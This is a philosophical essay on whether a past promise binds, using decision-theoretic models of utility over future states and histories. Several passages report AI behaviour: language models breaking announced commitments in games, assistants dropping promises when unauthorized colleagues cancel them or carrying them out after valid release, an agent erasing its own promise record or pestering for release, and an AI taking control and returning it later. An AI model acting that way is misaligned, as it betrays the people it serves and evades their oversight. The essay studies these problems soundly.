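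Shi and colleagues take this to show that models break promises easily, mostly because they pursue payoffs without reflection and not because they intend to deceive. This account of why models break promises is plausible, though, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a written explanation may not reveal everything that went into an answer. One of their examples should add to that doubt, because the explanation ends with the conclusion that the model should keep to its announced catch of 0 fish, but its recorded catch is 5.

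The 56.6% is harder to interpret, because a player that ignored its own announcement would still match it sometimes. The researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often, so such a player would depart from its announcement half the time in a game with two options and five times in six in a game with six. With three games of each kind, it would average about 67%. GPT-5-mini's rate is 66.7%. Most of the other models depart somewhat less often, which suggests that the announcement influenced them, though not strongly.

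It is also unclear whether the announcements were promises. The models did not choose them, no other player asked for an assurance or accepted one, and breaking them carried no penalty. The prompt also said that the goal was to maximise the final payout. In some situations, breaking the announcement would have helped everyone. Suppose the model is one of three fishermen sharing a lake that collapses if they take more than 9 fish in total. The model has supposedly announced that it will take 2, and the others have announced 4 each. If everyone does as announced, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model takes 1 instead, the lake survives, but this counts as a broken promise.

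Shi and colleagues argue that models that break even assigned commitments would probably break their own too. Vanberg's experiment with people gives some reason to doubt this, because dictators often kept their own promises but were little influenced by promises other people had made. An announcement that an experimenter assigns to a model might be more like someone else's promise than the model's own. Testing this would require letting models choose their own words, which Shi and colleagues suggest for future work. Other researchers have tested agents that keep a list of their commitments. Newer models may also behave differently.

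People do not always keep their word in such games either. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, analysed repeated games in which 42 people at a Chinese university played against agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The players could talk before each decision, and they failed to cooperate after 27.6% of their statements that they would. This figure is not directly comparable with the 56.6%, because the players chose what to say and nearly always announced cooperation.

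Zhang and colleagues also asked eight other language models to predict what the players would do. When players announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, the models put the chance of follow-through at 69% on average, but players followed through only 40% of the time. So a statement can raise expectations well beyond what the speaker's record supports, roughly as when a friend believes the profligate pal once more.

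### From motives to duties

Even if future experiments show that k is positive, so that people do care about their word as such, it would not follow that Ana's promise itself binds her. Her motive could still concern the future, since she may keep her word to avoid feeling guilty on Friday evening. She would feel guilty because of what she said on Tuesday, but avoiding that guilt would be an effect of keeping her word.

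Experiments also cannot distinguish people who are bound from people who only think they are. Vanberg says his results may show people responding to their "perception of the rights and obligations that apply". People who were wrong about their obligations would respond the same way.

Drawing a conclusion about duty from these results therefore requires another premise. The simplest would be that whatever moves ordinary people to keep a promise also makes it wrong to break one. Vanberg's result would then count against anyone who explains the duty by the promisee's expectations, whoever raised them. But the premise is doubtful. Hume thought promising exists because it is useful, yet his account of moral education would lead him to expect a motive that ignores consequences. And if about half of people are guilt-averse and half are not, someone who relies on the premise has to explain which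 half has the right motive.

Sinderbrand's *A Practical Theory of Promising* (2016) relies on a weaker premise. She holds that a promise transfers a right to a future action, and that this transfer depends on a social norm. The theory of social norms also helps to explain why people are motivated to keep promises, and she counts it in her account's favour that one theory can cover both the transfer and the motivation. This is reasonable if people are generally right about what they owe, but otherwise a theory could explain their behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about their duties.

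The experiments help more when a moral theory already includes a claim about how people behave. Rule-consequentialists, for example, judge rules by the results of accepting them. In the $5 version of the Santa Barbara game, A trusted B and B rolled in 20% of pairs without notes from B and in 50% with them. Such a pair earns $20 in total on average, compared with $10 if A stays out and $14 if A trusts B but B doesn't roll. This is some evidence that people do better where they give weight to promises, though it comes from only one small game.

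The expectation account also includes a factual claim, since Van Roojen's answer to the circularity objection requires Ben to have some reason to believe Ana before he considers her duty. As a rough illustration, suppose Vanberg's dictators would have rolled 54% of the time without a promise to their partner, as they did after a switch, and that their partners could foresee the 73% rate after a promise. In the simple model of Ben's confidence, *c* = *a* / (1 − *b*), *a* is 0.54, *c* is 0.73 and *b* is about 0.26. On those figures, Ben has a reason to believe Ana, and her promise gives him a moderately better one. No rate of promise-keeping can confirm Principle F, which determines whether she wrongs him by disappointing the confidence she gave him.

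## Which accounts fit a utility over future states

An experimenter can give two people the same expectation but base only one person's on a promise. A similar comparison can test moral theories. Each theory gives Ana a way to rank her options on Friday, and we can ask whether she could work out the ranking just from what would follow each option or would also need to know what happened on Tuesday.

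### States, histories and two kinds of utility

Divide time into steps from 0 to *T*. Let *s*ₜ be the state at step *t* and *a*ₜ what Ana does then. The history up to step *t* is

*h*ₜ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

The state includes where the letters are and what Ana and Ben believe, but not how things came to be that way. Assume also that the state is complete, so that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and on what people do from now on. Earlier events then affect the future only through their effects on the present state. Mathematicians call such a process Markov.

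A utility over future states is a function *u*(*s*ₜ₊₁, …, *s*_T). At step *t*, Ana ranks each act by the value of *u* she expects from it. A utility over histories is a function *U*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*_T), which can also depend on past states and on the acts themselves.

In a utility over future states, "future" has to mean after the moment of choice. On Monday the whole week is still ahead, so Ana could give a lower rank to any week in which she promises on Tuesday and stays away on Friday. If she uses the same ranking on Friday, she has to look back at Tuesday to apply it, so by then it is a utility over histories.

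Theorists of artificial agents often use the wider form. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of a utility function on trajectories, which are what this section calls histories. One reason for describing agents this way is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes. They showed that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

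- it can compare any two lotteries
- its preferences never run in a circle
- small changes in probability never abruptly reverse them
- mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves its preference between them unchanged.

These conditions allow an outcome to include past events, so a person can care about old promises and still be rational in this sense.

The narrower form is much easier to handle, though. With ten possible states and two possible acts at each step, a known starting point leads to 20¹⁰ histories after ten steps, or about ten trillion. A utility over histories could assign a different score to each, while a utility over final states needs only ten scores. *Math for AI safety* describes agents' need to maximise over an exponentially large space of trajectories as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

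### Byrnes's distinction

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, distinguishes preferences about future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences about future states chooses actions by how the world will be after they are over, typically long after. Wanting to tell the truth now, or to hold one's fork in the left hand, is a preference of the other kind. Byrnes thinks an agent can have both kinds, as people do. He wants to design AI systems that people can still switch off. If a system only wants humans to end up in control, it could take control from them and return it later. Wanting humans to remain in control rules that out, and Byrnes thinks this preference cannot be reduced to a ranking of states at some later date.

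Some promises also concern what happens before the final outcome. If Ana promises to look after Ben's cat for a fortnight, she breaks her promise if she starves it for twelve days, even if she feeds it up before he returns.

Critics of Byrnes's distinction have asked why an agent that can care about the years 3000 and 4000 can't also care about the time in between. Remaining in control would then mean being in control at every future moment. Byrnes allows preferences about several dates, but thinks that what happens during the course of action should not play a big role in them. The critics are right under the definition used here, because it counts every state after the choice, including each day of the cat's fortnight. This definition excludes much less than Byrnes's first category does. It mainly excludes the past, which he puts in the same category as table manners.

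Another critic argued that even preferences about whole histories are about what actually happens, whereas whether a machine can be switched off depends on what it would do if someone pressed the button. Ben's power to release Ana from her promise similarly depends on what she would do if he rang to cancel. If he never rings, nothing that happens on Friday shows whether she would have accepted the cancellation.

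A utility over histories can partly deal with this, because it also scores the histories in which he rings. But if it gives the highest score to every history in which Ana either delivers the letters or obtains Ben's release, she has a reason to pester him until he releases her. The critic raised the same worry about the button, since a machine scored on whether its behaviour matches the button has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. A better utility would also have to score how Ana got the release.

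### Two histories that lead to the same Friday

Earlier, Ana and Ben sincerely misremembered her vague answer as a promise, and their situation on Friday was exactly what it would have been if she had promised. With the definitions in place, the argument from that pair of histories runs as follows:

1. The state on Friday is the same after both histories. Ana therefore has the same options, and each option leads to the same future states with the same probabilities.
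2. A utility over future states gives each of those futures the same score, whichever history came first.
3. Each option therefore has the same expected utility after both histories, and Ana must rank her options in the same way.
4. If the promise matters in itself, there are some values of the two options for which she should rank them differently.
5. So no utility over future states can represent the view that the promise matters in itself.

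Suppose delivering the letters is worth 10 and helping at the book sale is worth 11. If Ben expects the letters and they don't come, his disappointment lowers the value of helping at the sale by 3. The table compares a utility that counts only these effects with a view like Ross's, on which a promise doubles the value of the delivery.

| What happened on Tuesday | Does Ben expect the letters? | Counting future states only | If a promise doubles the value |
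|---|---|---|---|
| Ana promised | yes | deliver, 10 to 8 | deliver, 20 to 8 |
| She did not, but both think she did | yes | deliver, 10 to 8 | deliver, 10 to 8 |
| Ana promised, but both have forgotten | no | sale, 11 to 10 | deliver, 20 to 11 |
| She did not, and nobody thinks she did | no | sale, 11 to 10 | sale, 11 to 10 |

The promise can make a practical difference even when Ben expects the letters. The two views recommend the same act here only because the sale is worth so little. If it were worth 14, it would still be worth 11 after subtracting Ben's disappointment. Someone who counts only future states would then go to the sale in both of the first two rows, by 11 to 10. On the other view, Ana should deliver the letters if she promised, by 20 to 11, and go to the sale if she didn't.

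Ana's memories are part of the state, so she remembers the same things after both histories and will act the same way, whatever she cares about. It may therefore seem that the argument matters only for judging what she ought to do and could never affect how anyone behaves.

But people are often unsure about the past. Suppose nobody expects the letters, and Ana finds an old note suggesting that she may have promised to deliver them. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to having promised. On the doubling view, delivery is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 10 + 10*q*, which is more than 11 if *q* is above 0.1. So if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she promised, she should deliver the letters. If she cares only about future states, the note matters only if it is evidence about what will happen, for instance that Ben may suddenly remember too.

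### When the past cancels out

A utility can include past events without affecting anyone's choices. Suppose a man has paid £12 for a film he isn't enjoying. Staying is worth −2 to him and leaving is worth 0. Subtracting the ticket price makes these −14 and −12, so he should still leave. Economists tell people to ignore such costs because they are the same whatever people do now.

More generally, the past makes no difference to how an agent ranks its options if its utility over histories has the form

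*U*(past, future) = *b*(past) + *k*(past) × *u*(future), where *k* is always positive.

The first term adds the same amount to every option, and the multiplier scales all the differences between them equally. Conversely, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, if the agent ranks every lottery over futures the same way whatever came before, its utility must have this form.

A promise that binds in itself doesn't fit the formula. The promise raises the value of delivering the letters from 10 to 20 and leaves the sale at 11, which changes their order. The advice to let bygones be bygones is sound about the cinema ticket, since the money is gone whether the man stays or leaves. But it gives Ana no reason to ignore her promise, because what she does now determines whether she breaks it.

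Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies agents whose preferences depend on what they have already been through. He notes that the relevant state for such an agent may be its entire history, even if the physical process is Markov. He treats two histories as equivalent only if they end in the same physical state, the agent values each future plan the same after one as after the other, and they remain equivalent when the same further step is added to both.

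The second condition is stricter than Ana's case requires, because it concerns the value of each plan, not just how the plans rank. Two men who paid different prices for the same bad film would have histories that are not equivalent, although both should leave. But Haskell's third condition matters for promises. On Wednesday, a promise about Friday may not yet affect any choice Ana has to make, but her histories with and without it would still not be equivalent, because they will require different choices later.

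### Accounts that look at results

Classical act-utilitarianism fits a utility over future states. The delivery, the sale and Ben's disappointment are all in the future, and any happiness people have already had adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best.

*Teleology, Consequentialism, and the Past* argues that a theory can judge acts by their outcomes and still take past promises and wrongs into account. It considers theories on which an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is maximally good. People usually assume that such theories cannot let permissibility depend on the past. The paper accepts this about classical act-utilitarianism but not about other theories of the same kind.

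Orsi's suggestion that a breach is bad in itself would be one of them. Suppose a breach has a badness of 2 and nobody expects the letters. The sale is worth 9 if Ana promised, so she should deliver the letters, and 11 if she didn't, so she should go to the sale. Under the theory, she should bring about the best outcome in both cases, but she cannot tell which outcome is best without knowing whether she promised on Tuesday.

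Someone who chooses a policy for its results can still have a utility over future states, because she uses it to rank policies rather than single acts. Suppose Ana could deliver letters for Ben in each of five weeks, and each delivery is worth 10. The best other use of her time is worth 4 in four of the weeks and 14 in the fifth.

- If she always delivers, she does 50 units of good.
- If she drops the letters in the fifth week and Ben trusted her throughout, she does 40 + 14 − 3, or 51.
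- If Ben realises from the start that she is like this, he never gives her any letters, and she does 16 + 14, or 30.

If *r* is the probability that Ben sees through her, dropping the letters when something better comes up is worth 51 − 21*r*. Always delivering is therefore the better policy if *r* is more than 1/21, or about 5%. The promise has no value of its own in this calculation. It is only one of the facts Ana responds to when she follows the policy.

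She gains from the policy because Ben responds to what sort of person she is, as the driver does in Parfit's hitchhiker. If he responded only to what she did, she would gain nothing from a policy that depended on her past promises. This follows from a standard result about Markov processes: when a utility simply adds up a score for each state, some policy based only on the present state does at least as well as any policy that also takes the past into account. So on the fifth Friday, her utility still ranks the sale above the letters, by 11 to 10.

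Rule-consequentialism has the same structure, except that the relevant results are those of nearly everyone accepting the rule. A theorist can use a utility over future states to choose the rule. But the rule requires Ana to do what she promised, so whether she acts rightly on Friday depends on what she said on Tuesday.

### Accounts based on the practice

Only some practice accounts fit a utility over future states. An account on which breaking a promise is wrong because it weakens the practice does fit, since only future effects matter. Hume's first motive also fits. It is the self-interest of a man who fears that nobody will trust him again, and his neighbours would distrust him just as much for breaking a promise they wrongly believed he had made.

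Rawls's principle of fairness fails the test. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it binds only people who have already "voluntarily accepted the benefits" of an institution or used it for their own ends. Nothing about the coming weekend would show whether Ana has done so.

Rawls can explain why Ana in particular has to carry the letters only by citing the moment when she made use of the practice. A practice theorist might point instead to the benefit she still gets from living among people who keep their word, but everyone else in town gets that benefit too.

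### Accounts based on expectation

Scanlon's Principle F is an expectation account, and disappointment lies in the future, but the principle does not fit a utility over future states because it applies only if the promisor voluntarily and intentionally leads the other person to expect something. Suppose a friend wrongly told Ben that Ana was taking the letters, so he is sure they will arrive. Ana hears of this and does nothing to encourage it. If the letters don't come, Ben will be just as disappointed as if she had promised, but under Principle F she owes him nothing.

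The two histories don't yet lead to the same present state, because Ana would remember that the friend, not she, had assured Ben. They would if she and Ben both came to believe, falsely, that she had assured him herself. With the sale worth 14, a utility over future states then ranks going to the sale above taking the letters, by 11 to 10, in both histories. Principle F requires her to take the letters only in the history where she really did assure him.

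The reliance and trust views fail for the same reason, which is that both depend on past events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reliance views as requiring the promisee to suffer some actual loss. If Ana stays away, Ben's loss would come after Friday, so a utility over future states can count it in full. But it cannot count the loss for more when Ben relied on Ana's own invitation than when he relied on a rumour. Likewise, it cannot count whether Ben accepted her invitation to trust her, because that was settled on Tuesday.

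A simpler expectation account does fit a utility over future states. It tells Ana to avoid disappointing people, whoever raised their hopes. Purely guilt-averse players would follow this rule in the trust experiments, but it does not distinguish a promise from a rumour. Scanlon's account keeps that distinction by making Ana's duty to prevent a future outcome depend on the past.

### Accounts on which the act itself binds

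Ross's duty of fidelity clearly doesn't fit a utility over future states, and neither do the theories on which promising exercises a normative power, because they all require someone to have done a particular thing at a particular time. Roman law made this requirement explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the jurist Gaius on the stipulatio, a procedure that created a verbal obligation through a question and a matching answer, such as "Do you promise? I promise."

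Darwall adds conditions on how the promisee came to accept the promise. He compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on an unwilling recipient, and says the promisee can demand that no one obtain his acceptance by force, manipulation or deception. Ownership depends on the past in the same way. If there are two identical umbrellas in Ben's hall, one a present from his sister and the other stolen from a café, he can't tell which one he owns by examining them.

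Owens might object that by Friday, Ben's right to decide is a present fact. If the description of the state includes that right, the real promise and the misremembered one lead to different states, and the argument fails. This description is consistent, but the right makes no difference to what anyone believes or to what will happen, and we can only find out whether Ben has it by asking what Ana said and whether he has since released her. Including the right in the state therefore adds a record of the past.

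Riedener and Schwind reject bare wrongings, but they belong in the same group because, on their view, only a real promise adds weight to Ana's reason for taking the letters.

| Account | What Ana needs to know about the past | Fits a utility over future states? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical act-utilitarianism | nothing | yes |
| A breach is bad in itself (Orsi) | whether she promised | no |
| Policies and rules chosen for their results | whether she promised, in order to follow the rule | yes for choosing the rule, no for judging the act |
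| Damage to the practice | nothing | yes |
| Fairness (Rawls) | whether she used the practice | no |
| Avoiding all disappointment | nothing | yes |
| Principle F (Scanlon) | who raised Ben's expectation, and how | no |
| Reliance and trust | whether Ben accepted her invitation | no |
| The act itself (Ross, Raz, Owens) | whether she promised, and whether he released her | no |

"Nothing" in the table means nothing for its own sake. An act-utilitarian would still want to know what Ana said on Tuesday if it helped to guess what Ben now expects.

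### Traces of the promise

The argument assumes that two different histories can lead to exactly the same state, but a physicist may doubt that this ever happens. When Ana spoke on Tuesday, she moved air, warmed the room slightly and changed connections in two brains. If the basic laws of physics are reversible, as physicists generally take them to be, the complete state of the world on Friday determines everything that came before. Different Tuesdays would then always lead to different Fridays, even if nobody could tell those Fridays apart.

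If each final state can have come from only one history, then any utility over histories can be turned into a utility over final states by giving each final state the score of the history that led to it. Under that assumption, even Ross's view is equivalent to a utility that depends only on the positions and motions of particles long after Ana and Ben are dead.

Byrnes accepts the point about reversibility but calls it an irrelevant technicality, because the resulting preferences would be unfathomably complicated. He seems right, at least about any agent that someone might build. To specify which arrangements of air molecules count as traces of a broken promise, someone would first have to score the histories and then work out where the molecules would end up. The molecules also matter only as evidence of what happened. If a gust of wind left the air exactly as a promise would have left it,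 Ross would not think anyone had acquired a duty.

Any description of a state that a person or machine can use also leaves out most of the detail, so different histories end in the same described state, and the argument applies to that description. Some traces of the past are large enough to include, such as a signed letter or a clear memory. A utility over future states can respond to these traces, but only for what they will bring about.

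### The fact that a promise was broken

Another objection does not depend on physics. If Ana goes to the sale, it will be true on Saturday that she broke a promise. Saturday is in the future, so it seems a utility over future states can give a lower score to any Saturday on which this is true.

Whether this works depends on what a description of a state includes. The sentence "Ana broke a promise" is true on Saturday because of what happened on Tuesday and Friday. Two possible Saturdays could be alike in everything happening that day, including what everyone remembers, and differ only in whether that sentence is true. They are the same state under the definition used here, so a utility over future states has to score them equally.

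A wider definition lets states include truths about the past. Ross's view then fits, but so does every other view, because the last state contains the whole history, and a utility over histories can make any conduct best. For any policy, such as breaking every promise made on a Tuesday, we can assign 1 to each history in which the agent always follows it and 0 to all others. An agent that maximises this utility will follow the policy. We therefore learn nothing about why promises bind from the fact that a view fits the wider definition.

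The paper on teleology and the past can also use the wider definition without contradiction, because its question is whether a theory that ranks outcomes can give weight to promises, and a theorist may count the past as part of an outcome. The claim that Ana's duty depends only on what will follow is narrower, and no one can defend it by counting a truth about Tuesday as something that will follow.

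## Putting a record of past promises into the state

Someone programming a machine to keep promises may need to add only a single fact to each state, such as whether the machine has an open promise to Ben. The states do not need to include every truth about the past. An ordinary state plus a record of relevant past events is called an augmented state.

### One extra bit

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) includes the example of a care robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes his pill exactly once every eight hours. The reward depends on history because the current state of the ward doesn't show when he last took a pill. But the most efficient planning methods require rewards that depend only on the present state, so planners expand the state to include enough history to determine the reward.

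In their simplest case, a fact *p* is either true or false, and the agent earns a reward only the first time *p* becomes true. The two original states don't show whether *p* has been true before. One extra bit records this, which makes four states, and only one of them carries a reward. The expanded process is equivalent to the original if it meets these conditions:

- Each expanded state corresponds to one original state and offers the same actions.
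- Each action leads to the corresponding next states with the same probabilities.
- The reward in an expanded state is the reward that the original process gives for the whole sequence of states leading there.

A policy that depends only on the current expanded state then receives the same reward as the matching history-dependent policy in the original process. Planners can therefore solve the easier problem and translate the solution back into a policy for the original process.

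Some of these methods describe the relevant history in a logic with the operator "since". The statement "*f* since *g*" is true now if *g* was true at some point and *f* has been true ever since. The marker for Ana's open promise could be

(not released and not delivered) since promised.

The marker switches on when Ana makes her promise and switches off when Ben releases her or she delivers the letters. If it is still on when Friday ends, she has broken her promise and the utility subtracts 3. Suppose nobody expects the letters. If Ana promised, delivering them is worth 10 and the sale is worth 11 − 3 = 8, so delivery ranks higher. If she never promised, the sale is worth 11 and ranks higher. The two histories that led to the same Friday now lead to Fridays with different markers, so a utility over future augmented states can rank Ana's options differently in each.

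This also requires far fewer states than storing whole histories. Ten states and two acts per step gave about ten trillion histories after ten steps. If a promise can be not yet made, open, closed or broken, adding its status gives only 40 augmented states. Ten separate promises would give about ten million, so the number of states can still become unwieldy. Thiébaux and colleagues try to keep it small with software that builds only the parts of the expanded process that the planner explores.

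### A promise as a single number

The record can sometimes be even more compact. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, study an employer who pays a worker over several steps and sees the results but not what the worker did. The employer benefits from being able to say that a worker who strays from the plan will earn less later. A payment policy based only on the present state can't do this, because it doesn't take into account how the worker got there.

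Bollini and colleagues replace the whole history with one number, the promise, which is how much the worker can expect to gain from now on by following the employer's recommendations. Their "promise-form" policy chooses payments and recommendations from the current state and this number, then updates the number. The policy is honest if the current promise equals the expected payment, minus the cost of the work, plus the expected next promise.

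For example, suppose the employer owes the worker 10 and recommends a task that costs him 2. If he does the task, success and failure are equally likely. After a success he gets 6 and a new promise of 10, and after a failure he gets 4 and a new promise of 4. On average he gets 5 in payment and 7 in promises, which leaves the 10 he was owed after subtracting his cost. If shirking makes failure certain, a shirker gets only 4 + 4, or 8, so the worker does better by doing the task.

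Bollini and colleagues prove that some honest policy of this form is as good for the employer as any policy that uses the full history. They also show how to find a nearly optimal one efficiently, whereas finding even a nearly optimal policy based on the state alone is computationally intractable in general.

For planning, then, a number can replace a history. But the promise in this model is an amount of benefit the worker can expect, while Ana promised Ben a particular errand. The model also assumes that the employer is committed to the policy from the start, so it does not explain why he should pay later, when paying no longer benefits him. Bollini and colleagues contrast their model with others in which the employer must choose the best contract afresh at each step. In those models, the employer cannot threaten to cut future pay, and policies based on the present state are enough.

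An agent may need a record even if it doesn't care about the past for its own sake. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a procrastinator who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of waiting. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The second plan looks best, but tomorrow he will face the same choice, play again for the same reason, and never start work.

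Pitis's solution is to store one number, a weight, for each objective. After a day of play, the procrastinator multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3.00, or 2.70. Playing for another day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43, or 2.68, so he starts work. With the stored weights, he keeps to his plan much as he might keep a promise to himself. But Pitis doubts that people should be stuck with their ancestors' preferences, and suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade over time. Ana cannot let her promise fade this way, because Ben has the power to cancel it and she does not.

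### Turning a duty into an outcome

Philosophers have a similar technique called consequentializing. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describes it as taking whatever is relevant to an act's rightness under a theory and using it to rank outcomes. Promises are a standard example. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's advice to restate a ban on breaking promises as the claim "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". If the ban is absolute, the ranking puts avoiding a breach ahead of any amount of other good. Ana's penalty of 3 is a milder version of the same idea.

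This only works if an outcome includes more than an act's effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if the act were performed, including whether the act would break a promise. Amartya Sen's rights consequentialism, for example, counts rights violations as part of the outcome. Orsi uses the same technique in suggesting that Ross's sum should include the badness of the breach itself.

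*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes Dreier's claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. Even if this is true, two theories can agree about which acts are right and disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two theories on which people may do only what maximises pleasure, in one case because God wills it and in the other because such acts have the best outcomes.

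Ana's marker makes the promise count on Friday, but here too someone first had to decide that breaking a promise matters and set the penalty at 3. The marker is useful because it lets the machine use fast planning methods and weigh a promise against other goods. But it doesn't show that the duty comes from the promise's consequences, because the penalty applies only if Ana really did promise on Tuesday.

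Brown also considers the worry that consequentialism becomes empty if every theory can take this form. He is as generous as he can be to consequentializers, letting "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise, but he still finds theories that can't be put in consequentialist form. Two of his conditions on consequentialism matter for promises. Agent neutrality requires a single ranking of outcomes for everyone, which excludes theories on which each person should care specially about her own promises. The other condition excludes moral dilemmas. Suppose Ana had promised the same afternoon to both Ben and the neighbour. On some theories, she would act wrongly whichever promise she kept. But if she has only two options, at least one is no worse than the other, so a theory on which she ought to maximise the good must permit it.

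*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* argues that even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics cannot be properly recast as forms of consequentialism. A ranking of outcomes that leaves out features relevant to those theories gives different verdicts from theirs, while including those features produces a theory that is no longer a substantive version of consequentialism.

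These limits barely constrain the design of a single artificial agent. It doesn't need to share its ranking with anyone, and its designer normally just wants it to do something acceptable. A utility that can depend on any past fact can still make any policy best, so it rules out no behaviour.

A small record fixed in advance limits what the utility can depend on. If the marker shows only whether a promise is open, the utility can't depend on whether the promise was made on Tuesday or Wednesday. It also can't depend on whether Ben obtained the promise by threats or Ana made it freely. Including that distinction requires another field in the record, and choosing the fields means taking a view about which promises bind.

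### Getting around the record

In the planning framework, Ana cannot tamper with the marker. The conditions for equivalence tie it to the states the process has passed through, so she can change it only by changing what happens. But a real agent has to store its record somewhere, such as a notebook or a database, and may be able to alter it.

Suppose the utility depends on the promise only through the stored marker, and Ana can erase the marker, which lowers her utility by 0.5. Delivering the letters is worth 10, and going to the sale with the marker in place is worth 8. Erasing the marker and then going to the sale is worth 11 − 0.5, or 10.5, so that is her best option. Most people would say she still owes Ben the delivery.

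The designer could make the record harder to alter. If erasing it lowers Ana's utility by more than 1, delivering the letters is again her best option. This may be sensible engineering, but she would deliver them only because tampering lowers her utility too much. Alternatively, the designer could subtract 3 from her utility if she actually breaks a promise, and treat the marker only as evidence. Erasing it would then leave her with 11 − 3 − 0.5, or 7.5, so she would have no reason to do it. But her utility would again depend on history.

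Even a perfectly secure marker leaves Ana with a reason to pester Ben for a release. Suppose pestering costs 0.5 in irritation, and *r* is the chance that he gives in. If he does, she goes to the sale, and otherwise she delivers the letters. Pestering is then worth

11*r* + 10(1 − *r*) − 0.5 = 9.5 + *r*,

which is better than delivering straight away if *r* is more than one half. If he always gives in, pestering is worth 10.5, the same as erasing the marker. The marker would correctly show that he released her, so only a record of how she got the release could discourage this.

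An agent that minimises broken promises may also break one to prevent others. Suppose Ana's bicycle is failing. If she skips Ben's delivery to get the bicycle repaired, she can keep five later promises that she would otherwise have to break. Suppose also that the repair and the later errands have no other value. Delivering Ben's letters gives 10 − 15, or −5, and getting the repair gives −3, so breaking the promise to Ben has the higher utility.

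This resembles the objection that Ana would have to break her promise to stop two strangers from breaking theirs. In Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore calls a rule against breaking her promise in such a case an agent-centred restriction and says that deontologists ultimately base it on a duty to respect persons. Consequentialists usually reply by giving Ana's own breaches extra weight in her ranking, because she has a special responsibility for her own promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to Sen, among others.

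That reply doesn't help with the bicycle case, because all six promises are Ana's. Her ranking would have to favour whichever promise is at stake in her present choice, so it would change from one choice to the next. Intuitions are also less firm here than in the case of the two strangers. If she has already made all six promises and can't keep them all, breaking one to keep the other five looks reasonable. If she hasn't yet made the other five, she can choose not to make them.

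| Way around the record | How it compares with delivery | Possible repair | Does the repair bring history back in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the marker | 10.5 to 10 | make erasing cost more than 1 | no, but Ana is then responding to the cost |
| Erase the marker | 10.5 to 10 | score the actual breach, not the marker | yes |
| Press Ben for release | up to 10.5 to 10 | record how he came to release her | yes |
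| Break one promise to prevent five breaches | −3 to −5 | give extra weight to the promise at stake now | yes, because it depends on what she promised and to whom |

### Who may cancel an assistant's promise

AI assistants can also misjudge a promise without trying to get around it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can keep track of what they owe when several colleagues share one assistant. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises it will. Somebody later cancels the request, and then an automatic message announces that the agenda is ready.

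Following Owens and earlier work on artificial agents, Wei and colleagues give the power of release to Alice, anyone she names, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Seniority alone does not let her manager cancel the booking. An assistant can therefore go wrong by dropping a promise because the wrong person cancelled it, which they call unauthorized release, or by carrying out a promise after a valid release, which they call override.

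They wrote 1,440 episodes, covering 15 situations, two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings. They used two kinds of promise to tune the prompts and the judging, and reported results for the 1,080 episodes with the other six kinds. Four of the six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other two were gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol.

When the operator gave no policy on who could cancel, the smaller Qwen model carried out the promise in 69% of the runs in which Alice had cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged her cancellation, then made the booking a few turns later when the agenda was ready. The larger Qwen model never carried out the promise after Alice cancelled it directly. But when an ordinary colleague cancelled it directly, the larger Qwen model dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%, mostly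 without asking Alice.

Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, as Llama did in 64% of runs, so a dropped promise doesn't always mean that the model followed the wrong person. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague in at least 67% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models a record of the open promise and whom the assistant owed it to. This reduced unauthorized release in most models but could increase override, because the record still showed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, then fell to 32% when the record also showed valid releases. A marker for a promise must therefore turn off when the promise is validly released.

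Finally, they let five of the models keep their own list of promises and update it after each message. The table gives the results in percentages. An "invalid release" is an entry that records a cancellation by someone who had no power to cancel. A response counts as correct only if the assistant also informs the promisee when it should, such as after her delegate cancels.

| Model | Override: no list → list | Invalid releases: list only → list and policy | Correct: policy only → list and policy |
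|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 6 | 67 → 46 | 44 → 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 0 | 77 → 1 | 63 → 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 4 | 84 → 14 | 59 → 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 24 | 85 → 68 | 35 → 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 49 → 83 |

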